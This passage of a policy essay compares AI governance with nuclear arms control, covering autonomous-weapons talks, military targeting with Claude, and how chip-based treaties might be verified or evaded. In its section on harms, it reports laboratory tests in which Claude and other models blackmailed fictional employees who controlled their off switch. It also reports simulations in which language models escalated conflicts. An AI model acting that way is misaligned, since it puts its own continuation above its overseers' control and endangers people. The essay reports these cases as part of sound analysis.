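- The United States preferred voluntary norms. The Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not ban autonomous weapons.
- Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already cover the matter, and raised procedural objections throughout.
- Israel also opposed a timetable for a binding agreement, while India had earlier called a treaty premature.
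- France and Germany were among 50 states that asked in October for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not join them and has argued in the past that existing law is enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*.
- China has said since 2018 that it could support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. It defines them so narrowly, as weapons that nobody can call off once launched, among other conditions, that a ban on its terms would affect few real weapons.

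Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against. But most of the 130 have no killer robots to give up, so they sacrifice little by supporting one.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened over the last two days. Løvold's organisation campaigns for a treaty, but the details agree with the news reports. A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all the operative parts were in brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol" and then, after further concessions, an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning the text still included the words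 "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and decide afterwards whether it will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, defended this as a significant step forward. He told reporters that the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which they only regulate, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. After more than a decade of talks, no state has accepted a new legal limit on autonomous weapons, and there is no sign that the talks have slowed anyone's programme.

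Russian obstruction explains the wording, but autonomous weapons would be difficult to limit anyway. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms they are hard to distinguish, because a drone that waits for a human command and one that does not can be the same aircraft with different software. They are also increasingly useful in war, and both armies in Ukraine want drones that keep working when the enemy jams the signal. By contrast, few generals wanted blinding laser weapons, which members of the same convention banned in 1995, before any army depended on them. That ban has largely held.

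Løvold thinks willing states should now negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the convention. Governments did this with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, after talks within the convention failed to produce a ban. More than 160 countries joined and destroyed tens of millions of mines, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A treaty on autonomous weapons could start the same way and might stigmatize the weapons even among countries that refused to sign. It would be less likely to hold where the danger of war is greatest. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

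## Does AI resemble the weapons technologies or the commercial ones?

AI has become an industry separate from robotics, and more than a billion people use it, mostly as ordinary software. In most respects it resembles genetics more than nuclear technology. The main exception is that only a few organisations can afford to build the best models.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Genetics | AI in late 2026 |
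|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for development | Governments at first, later power companies too | Governments, charities and companies | Mostly companies |
| Cost of entry | High, mostly for making fissile material | Low for routine work, though a dangerous project takes skill | Enormous for a leading model, small for using a released one |
| Physical inputs | Uranium and plutonium | Cheap, widely sold supplies and synthetic DNA | Advanced chips and electricity |
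| Ease of copying | Designs copy easily, material does not | Organisms copy themselves, but handling them takes skill | Anyone with the weights can copy them in hours |
| Range of civilian uses | Narrow | Wide within medicine, farming and industry | Most kinds of work done on a computer |
| How harm occurs | Suddenly, and almost certainly through a government | Through an outbreak, accidental or deliberate | In several ways, some of them gradual |
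| Agreement about the danger | Nearly universal since 1945 | Broad about weapons, weaker about research | Little |

### Who pays, and what it costs to start

AI is at least as commercial as Joy expected. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are on course to make more than $720 billion of capital investments in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024 (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). The US government spent $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project, or about $35 billion in today's money. These four companies spend that much every two or three weeks. Some of the money goes on warehouses and ordinary data centres, but the companies spent 84 percent more in the third quarter than a year before (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), mainly because of AI.

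AI is more clearly privately funded in the United States than in China. According to Quartz's summary of Stanford HAI's index, private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but Chinese government funds have also invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies since 2000.

The cost of entry depends on whether a developer wants to lead or to follow. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's overall index of capability. Moonshot used about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so it needed much less computing power:

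$$\frac{5.0 \times 10^{26}}{5.8 \times 10^{24}} \approx 86$$

The Grok 4 figure is speculative, and Moonshot could learn from other companies' work. By January the best American models were also well ahead of Grok 4. But even if the ratio is wrong by a factor of four, Moonshot reached Grok 4's level six months later with about a twentieth of the computing power.

The cost of a bomb has never fallen like this, because every bomb still needs several kilograms of fissile material. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, US defence secretary Robert McNamara worried in 1963 that the cost of acquiring nuclear weapons might fall by "a factor of two to five", allowing many more countries to build them.

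### Why copied weights have no nuclear counterpart

Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both depend on scarce inputs. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced model requires specialised chips. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count this as the one fortunate similarity between the two technologies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so chips are at least one input that governments might control.

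But chips differ from fissile material, which goes into the bomb itself, so each additional bomb needs more of it. Chips are closer to an enrichment plant, because developers use them to produce a model's weights, which can then be copied anywhere.

The weights are a computer file. Reported model sizes have stayed near one trillion weights for three years, according to Stanford HAI, although several leading companies no longer publish theirs. If each weight takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, sending it takes a little over two hours:

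$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes} \times 8\ \text{bits per byte}}{10^{9}\ \text{bits per second}} = 8{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 2.2\ \text{hours}$$

Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build a bomb after Fuchs gave it the design.

A company also keeps all of its weights when someone steals a copy. IAEA inspectors look for nuclear material that has gone missing, but after a theft of weights, the equivalent of "material unaccounted for" would be zero.

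A thief needs chips to run the model. A terabyte of weights fits in the memory of a single server with about eight top-end chips, whereas companies train leading models on tens of thousands. The supply of chips limits how many copies a thief can run at once, but it probably won't stop a thief from running one.

Genetics is a closer parallel to AI, since one vial of bacteria can be grown into a large stock. But making the 1918 influenza virus from a downloaded genome takes skill in the laboratory, and much more skill than running a downloaded AI model.

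Most copies leave a developer's control because the developer releases them. In 2025 companies still most often kept the weights and let customers send requests to their computers, as they did for 45 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count. The next most common arrangement was to publish the weights without restrictions. A company that keeps its weights can refuse a customer, watch for misuse and withdraw the model, but it can no longer do so once it publishes the weights. Klyman and Piliero point out that users can also cheaply retrain a released model to remove its safety limits.

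Estimates of how far these "open-weight" models trail the best closed ones vary with the test:

- Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its overall index between January and May 2026.
- For cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October. A British government institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
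- *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten where they are private.

The private tests are probably the better guide because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Even ten months is short compared with the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

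### Civilian uses, and the Maven system

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and its disappearance would affect few other industries. AI is used across most of the economy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the journalist Derek Thompson that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once.

Klyman and Piliero think AI has no equivalent of the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes, but they overstate how sharp that line is. They say reprocessing spent fuel has no peaceful purpose, yet Japan built its Rokkasho plant to do it for power stations. Nuclear inspectors can still use laboratory measurements of uranium enrichment. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to no more than about 5 percent, while weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. No measurement of a language model shows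 whether its owner will use it for medicine or for making nerve agents.

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI software for targeting, shows how far the two uses overlap. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew the next year after its employees protested, and the data analysis company Palantir took over most of the work. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how officers use the software:

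1. The system gathers data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources. The US command responsible for the Middle East was using 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models mark possible targets on a screen, and analysts check the labels.
3. An officer picks a target, and the software ranks the forces that could strike it by time, distance and fuel.
4. The officer orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

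Palantir also connected Maven to Claude, the language model that Anthropic sells to businesses and the public. Officers can ask it questions in ordinary English, and such a model can look for patterns across thousands of detections. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a *Washington Post* report that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

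The war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. The total passed 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to White House figures cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). It is hard to tell how much Claude contributed. One anonymous official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition.

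An inspector who examined a copy of Claude's weights could not have told whether it was drafting contracts or ranking missile sites. Even a version that Anthropic had adapted for secret work would presumably have been mostly the same as the civilian one. Because Claude also has so many civilian uses, it seems to belong in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. The military equipment around the model is easier to recognise, since civilians don't have classified targeting networks or cruise missiles. Governments may therefore find it easier to restrict a particular military use, such as nuclear command, than to restrict the model itself.

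Maven also differs from the wartime Army's plutonium program in who owned the technology. DuPont ran the Hanford reactors but did not own the plutonium, whereas Anthropic owned Claude and had a contract that barred the Pentagon from using it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop those terms in 2026, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and signed agreements with its competitors.

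### How AI could do harm

Nuclear weapons cause unmistakable harm, and so far only governments have had them. AI could cause harm in several ways.

**Deliberate misuse** is closest to Joy's fear. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that an AI agent might soon arrange the production of a dangerous virus for someone with no training. If he is right, AI would remove the need for skill, which is still one of the main protections in genetics.

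**Mistakes** happen when people rely on a system that is wrong or out of date, or that works too fast for them to check.

**AI systems acting against their operators** have no nuclear parallel, since a bomb has no aims. Smith quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that in laboratory tests Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its off switch, and that other companies' models often did the same.

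*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University, warns of **gradual disruption**. It compares AI to a nuclear winter, with uncertain effects that spread from one system to another. It cites disinformation and political polarisation as effects that have already begun.

Controls that reduce one of these risks may do little about another. Keeping a model's weights secret makes misuse harder, but it would not stop an army from trusting a bad target list from the model.

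### The missing Hiroshima

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others reject the comparison, so there is far less agreement about AI than there was about nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Klyman and Piliero regard nuclear governance as a response to those attacks and hope that governments will regulate AI without a similar catastrophe. Smith is more pessimistic and thinks governments have not treated AI agents as weapons mainly because nobody has yet used one in a major attack, much as few people thought of airliners as weapons before 11 September 2001.

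The most obvious candidate for such a shock in 2026 is the American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare puts it at over 170. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. According to Klare, the military's preliminary assessment was that the site had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told *The New York Times* that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

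Minab has not changed opinion about AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb, and it probably won't. The atomic bombs killed at least 100,000 people, and nobody could blame the deaths on anything else. At Minab, an old map might have led to the same strike without any AI. O'Connor recalls that an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Harm from AI will often involve human mistakes too, so people could still argue about the cause of even a much larger disaster.

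Minab is also a case of a government misusing, or at least failing to check, a system it controlled, so a state monopoly on AI would not have prevented it.

But Hiroshima's importance is easy to exaggerate. The bombing produced agreement about the danger but not about what to do, and the Baruch Plan failed within months. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the bombing. By then McNamara had listed eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. According to Asterisk, the United States and the Soviet Union formed a tacit partnership against this expected spread. Only four of the eight countries ever built nuclear weapons.

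Governments have also restricted weapons without a catastrophe to prompt them, as when they banned blinding lasers, but they gave up little by doing so and would give up a great deal by seriously limiting AI. The lack of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, but a disaster would not guarantee a good one.

### Kahn and Horowitz's case against non-proliferation

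Two defence researchers, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, give a clear statement of the opposing view in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nuclear non-proliferation is essentially an export cartel. It works because its members control materials that others cannot easily get elsewhere.
2. AI has no input that governments can withhold in this way. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, China may learn to make its own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.
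3. Even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes useful by degrees. A country that cannot get the best model can do most of what it wants with one slightly worse.
4. AI is a general-purpose technology with far more civilian than military uses, so treating it as a weapon draws attention away from most of what it does.

They conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would waste effort. They would rather extend existing institutions such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for things many people may lawfully have.

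The second premise is partly wrong about the present. Uranium ore is fairly common, and although enriching it is difficult, more than a dozen countries have done it. Production of leading AI chips is more concentrated than that. Kahn and Horowitz reply that this concentration is temporary, which is plausible. Their stronger argument is that a cartel that controls chips can't stop people from copying model weights that are already public.

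The third premise holds for most uses of AI today. An army that sorts drone video with last year's model is at a disadvantage, but not one large enough to lose it the war. The premise would fail if one developer reached a level of AI that gave it a lasting advantage over everyone else. Kahn and Horowitz accept that "superintelligence" might do this, but in mid-2025 they called it "an ambiguous and unproven concept". They were also unsure whether the danger of AI helping amateurs make weapons of mass destruction was real or hypothetical. GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox make it harder to treat misuse of open models in general as hypothetical, but they don't settle the question about weapons of mass destruction.

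Their alternatives are also stricter than they sound. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. This is licensing, which American law has also required for private reactors since 1954. Kahn and Horowitz have a good argument against copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a much weaker one against requiring permission for the most capable models.

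### The best case for the nuclear comparison

Those who favour comparing AI to weapons can accept that it is a general-purpose technology and still base the comparison on the scale of the possible harm. Few technologies have led governments to plan for the deaths of millions of people, and nuclear weapons provide the longest record of how states behave when facing harm on that scale.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy the company (quoted in Gruber 2026). Smith adds that a state must have a monopoly on force to remain a state. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers predict, governments will therefore try to take control of it, whoever paid to develop it.

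This seems right as a prediction of what governments will want, but weaker as a prediction of what they can achieve. A government can seize a company and its best model, but not the copies of older models that people have already downloaded, which are only months behind. Smith's own worry about the whole public having agents is a reason to doubt that a monopoly would work.

The rivalry between the United States and China over AI also resembles the early nuclear race, though the gap between the rivals is smaller. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points, according to Quartz, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946. Most scholars in Hatz's review avoid calling AI development as a whole an arms race, because much of the competition is over ordinary products. But Klyman and Piliero think the two countries have enough of the world's computing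 power to set rules together, as the superpowers did for nuclear weapons.

AI scientists are also issuing warnings, as Szilard and his colleagues did. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Sceptics can reply that he sells the product, and that calling it immensely powerful is good advertising. Szilard had no financial stake in the bomb. But a chief executive who invites regulation is taking a commercial risk, and many academics with nothing to sell signed the 2023 statement. The warnings are a good reason to take the danger seriously, but they are not evidence that nuclear-style controls would work.

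### What 43 studies took from the nuclear case

Hatz reviewed the research that uses nuclear history to advise on AI. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work, followed up reference lists and kept 43 studies that drew explicitly on the nuclear case to offer lessons for AI. She found that they applied it to four problems:

- **The early development of a dangerous technology.** Ord concludes from Soviet spying that developers should not put off safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind.
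- **International security and strategy.** Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. In their version, a country would hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because its rivals could attack the AI infrastructure it depended on.
- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is a frequent model, but most studies that discuss it also stress its limits, and many recommend combining features of several organisations.
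- **Safety regulation within a country.** Some studies borrow from the licensing of nuclear power, where an operator has to show in advance that risks are below a set level. Others look at nuclear liability law, which usually makes the operator responsible for an accident, limits the amount it owes and requires insurance.

Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. Concepts such as deterrence help researchers describe what is different about AI. Researchers can also learn from the comparison when a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. And the comparison makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered putting all dangerous nuclear work under international ownership.

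This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not rebut Kahn and Horowitz, who object to using nuclear institutions as a template. A famous precedent can also make bad proposals seem respectable, as well as good ones. Hatz's selection of studies may have favoured the comparison too, because it left out work that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, which probably removed some of the analogy's critics.

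The studies of domestic regulation are the most optimistic of the four groups. Their lessons depend least on AI resembling a bomb, because they come from nuclear power stations, which private companies own and run under licence. A government can also apply these lessons without first reaching an agreement with its rivals.

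## Could an agreement limiting AI be verified?

If rival governments agreed to limit AI, each would need a way to check that the other was complying. Vaynman and Volpe forecast that AI will fall in their "dead zone", where almost no agreement is workable. Any difference between a military AI system and a civilian one would probably lie deep in the software, so inspectors would need to see how the system works. But armed forces and companies are building AI into so many other things that even a brief look might expose unrelated weapons or trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe do not expect this problem to go away as governments understand the technology better.

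Their advice for the dead zone is to regulate behaviour instead. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Some evidence supports this rule. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an experiment in which researchers put five language models in charge of simulated countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. A later test of 12 newer models had similar results.

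But other governments could not check such a promise before a crisis. And if the model itself is dangerous, because thieves might copy it or its operators might lose control of it, governments would have to limit how developers make models as well as how armies use them.

### Making military AI easier to recognise

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, accepts most of Vaynman and Volpe's diagnosis but argues that military and civilian AI are easier to tell apart at some stages than at others. The same chips can train a model for a hospital or an army, and a very general model suits both. The differences are clearer at deployment, since a drone needs a small model that runs on board and can navigate, whereas an office assistant runs in a data centre. Hickey therefore prefers limits on particular weapons platforms to limits on models.

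Hickey also proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after the agreement that let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Governments would test each other's models for dangerous abilities. Testing reveals less than inspecting the code, because testers see only how the model responds. But Hickey concedes that governments may not want to share test results for secret military models, and that it would be hard to confirm which model a weapon is running because its owner can easily change the software.

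Missile inspectors had a similar problem with the Soviet SS-20, which the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned, because it looked much like the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, according to Fujimoto and Benz, but no comparable measurement exists for a language model.

In 2024 Hickey described the military use of large general-purpose models as very limited, and was unsure whether civilian and military models would stay different for tasks such as planning. Two years later the US military was choosing targets in Iran with a system connected to Claude, so that difference seems not to have lasted for planning. Limits on weapons platforms could still work for drones and missiles, but would not affect the model that helps choose targets.

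### Counting chips instead

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, focuses on hardware, which avoids the problem of telling military from civilian AI. If an agreement limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model, for any purpose, inspectors have to find and measure large training runs but do not have to decide what the models are for.

The remaining problem is that inspections could expose secrets. Baker notes that states have shared sensitive information before. Nearly all have told inspectors where their nuclear power facilities are, and the superpowers even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Protecting secrets under an AI agreement would also depend on unfinished technology that would let chips prove how they had been used without revealing the model or its data. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI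 chips would cost less than nuclear safeguards do, or at most about ten times as much.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses what could be verified under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and heavy use of AI by armies and spies. It concludes that governments could not verify rules about computing in data centres today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They would install monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where software could examine secret material and report only whether it broke the rules. The researchers expected verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years.

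If they are right, Vaynman and Volpe's forecast is sound for AI-enabled weapons but too pessimistic for large-scale training. It still describes the present fairly well, because nobody has built a system that would prove it wrong.

### How a chip-based agreement would work

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer one of the most detailed drafts. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run of more than $10^{24}$ operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. Other proposals set different limits, but a chip-based agreement would need roughly these steps:

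1. **Register the chips.** Production depends on TSMC, three makers of fast memory and one Dutch company, ASML, whose machines print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a fairly small number of factories could record each new chip's identifier and follow the chip to a declared data centre. Baker suggests meters on the production machines and checks at the factory gates, in case a manufacturer under-reports its output. Governments would also have to declare the chips already in use.
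2. **Locate the data centres.** Each government lists its sites. Others check the list against satellite images, electricity records, sales documents and tips from whistleblowers.
3. **Measure the training runs.** An inspector standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing, so this step needs special equipment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe several kinds, including security features inside the chips and devices that intercept the data passing between them. In another method, inspectors rerun parts of a declared job on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. Power meters estimate how much computing the whole site did, and the operator has to account for all of it.
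4. **Inspect.** Inspectors pick identifiers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. They also look for undeclared rooms, and can demand access to suspicious sites elsewhere.
5. **Respond to violations.** Scher and colleagues would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, governments could take direct action to disrupt the project.

The response to a violation would have to be quick, since a large training run might take only about three months. A government that expelled inspectors but kept its data centres could finish a banned model before sanctions had much effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Dismantling the chips would give other countries far more warning, perhaps a decade, but it would end most ordinary uses of AI, which the researchers want to preserve.

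Much of the measuring equipment is not ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most were the least developed. Software can already recognise AI training from power use and other signals with 95 percent accuracy, but only when the operator is not trying to fool it. A meter inside the chip would be more reliable. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centres.

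Ansari argues that the hardware only has to show evidence of tampering, not prevent it. IAEA seals work this way, and this standard is much easier to meet. Baker and colleagues add that interviews, whistleblower schemes and intelligence work need little new technology, so governments could begin with those. How well these methods would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

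### How many hidden chips would defeat the limit?

Suppose the agreement bans training runs of more than $10^{26}$ operations, about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that came out in 2022, can in theory do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice, or $4 \times 10^{14}$. A run that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would need

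$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 29{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

A patient violator could manage with about 8,000 chips over a year.

It would be hard to take these chips from the register unnoticed. Suppose a country has registered ten million chips and secretly moves 29,000 of them, or 0.29 percent. If inspectors ask to see 1,030 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

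$$1 - (1 - 0.0029)^{1030} \approx 0.95$$

About a thousand checks would be enough, as long as the operator cannot fake an identifier or return a missing chip before inspectors check for it. Chips are easier to control than plutonium powder in this respect, because inspectors can count them exactly.

Measuring what chips are doing presents the same problem as measuring plutonium at large reprocessing plants, because the same percentage error amounts to more as the operator gets bigger. If a company runs a million registered chips and the meters are accurate to within 3 percent, the error is equivalent to 30,000 chips, enough for a banned training run every 100 days.

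Chips that were never registered are even harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The violator in this example needs only 30,000 chips, or 3 percent of that million. Even if governments registered 99.8 percent of the world's chips, the missing 0.2 percent would be about 40,000 chips, more than the violator needs.

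That is probably too pessimistic, because most of the missing chips are likely to be spread among small companies with nothing to hide. A violator would have to gather 29,000 of them, house them and supply about 29 megawatts of power. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, which corresponds to about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Sites above 10 megawatts usually have rows of cooling towers that look odd next to a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

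The obvious way to cheat is therefore to split the run between several small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that several groups of about 5,000 chips each might train a large model together. Six such groups would be enough here, each using about 5 megawatts. Training over long distances is less convenient, but Harack and colleagues assume developers will learn to do it with little loss of efficiency.

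The choice of limit matters a great deal. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Pause Button" that would stop runs above $10^{25}$ operations through a chip register, licences and caps built into the hardware. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban runs only above $10^{27}$. On the same assumptions as before:

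| Limit (operations) | Where it comes from | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Could satellites find a single site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | Scher and colleagues | 290 | 0.3 megawatts | Very unlikely |
| $10^{25}$ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 | 3 megawatts | Probably not |
| $10^{26}$ | The example here | 29,000 | 29 megawatts | Probably, unless someone had disguised it |
| $10^{27}$ | Two other proposals | 290,000 | 290 megawatts | Almost certainly |

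A strict limit stops more of the dangerous models but is much harder to enforce. To make enforcement easier, Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach the proposed limit of $10^{24}$ operations. This rule only helps if hidden chips can be found, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding them is the part of the system most likely to fail. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

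### Better algorithms and smuggled chips

Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, the number of chips that could match today's $10^{26}$ run after $t$ years is

$$N(t) = \frac{29{,}000}{3^{t}}$$

This gives about 9,700 chips after one year, 1,100 after three and 120 after five. The satellites would be little use after the first year. Ansari's estimate implies that meters inside chips would not be widespread for at least five and a half years, by which time the same model might need only about 70 chips. The trend may not last that long, but it could also speed up. One invention, the "transformer" design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of progress.

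Al Ramiah and colleagues want a panel of experts to lower the limit as algorithms improve. This would keep the rule up to date, but inspectors would be unable to detect more of the violations. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient. They admit that this is "normally a bad idea", but argue that ordinary home computers might otherwise become dangerous enough to need monitoring.

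This is relinquishment in Joy's sense, and it is the least verifiable part of their treaty. They think verification is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But a good idea about algorithms may take only a few people and a modest number of chips to test. AI systems are also doing a growing share of AI research, so a list of human experts may soon be much less useful.

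Smuggling has already happened on the scale of the worked example. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. Its middle estimate was 140,000, enough for almost five banned runs at once. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026). These smugglers were evading American export controls, which China opposes. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have promised to help stop them. Registering chips at the factory would make missing ones easier to notice, but chips smuggled before the treaty began would still be missing.

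### Copied weights and the falling price of use

A limit on training would not restrict models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published, took about $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, five times their proposed limit. Anyone who has downloaded it could keep it, and the proposed treaty would let people go on using current models. A violator could also improve a downloaded model. The treaty would cap this kind of further training at $10^{23}$ operations, but 29 chips could do that many in 100 days, and satellites would not find so few chips.

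Existing models are also becoming cheaper to use. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold each year. This estimate covers the cost of running models, not training them, so it does not mean that the number of chips in the example will fall 13-fold from 29,000. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about 13 times as much work of a given quality after one year and about 170 times as much after two. A hidden cluster too small to train a leading model might therefore run many copies of a stolen one.

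Developers can also get better answers by letting a model work on a problem for longer. As running models gets cheaper, a training limit restricts less of what an AI system can do. Scher and colleagues want to act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous simply to run, because once one exists, governments would have to monitor use as well as training, which would be far more intrusive. A training limit would probably do more to slow the next generation of models than to prevent misuse of the current one.

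### Inspectorates, bargains, ownership and sabotage

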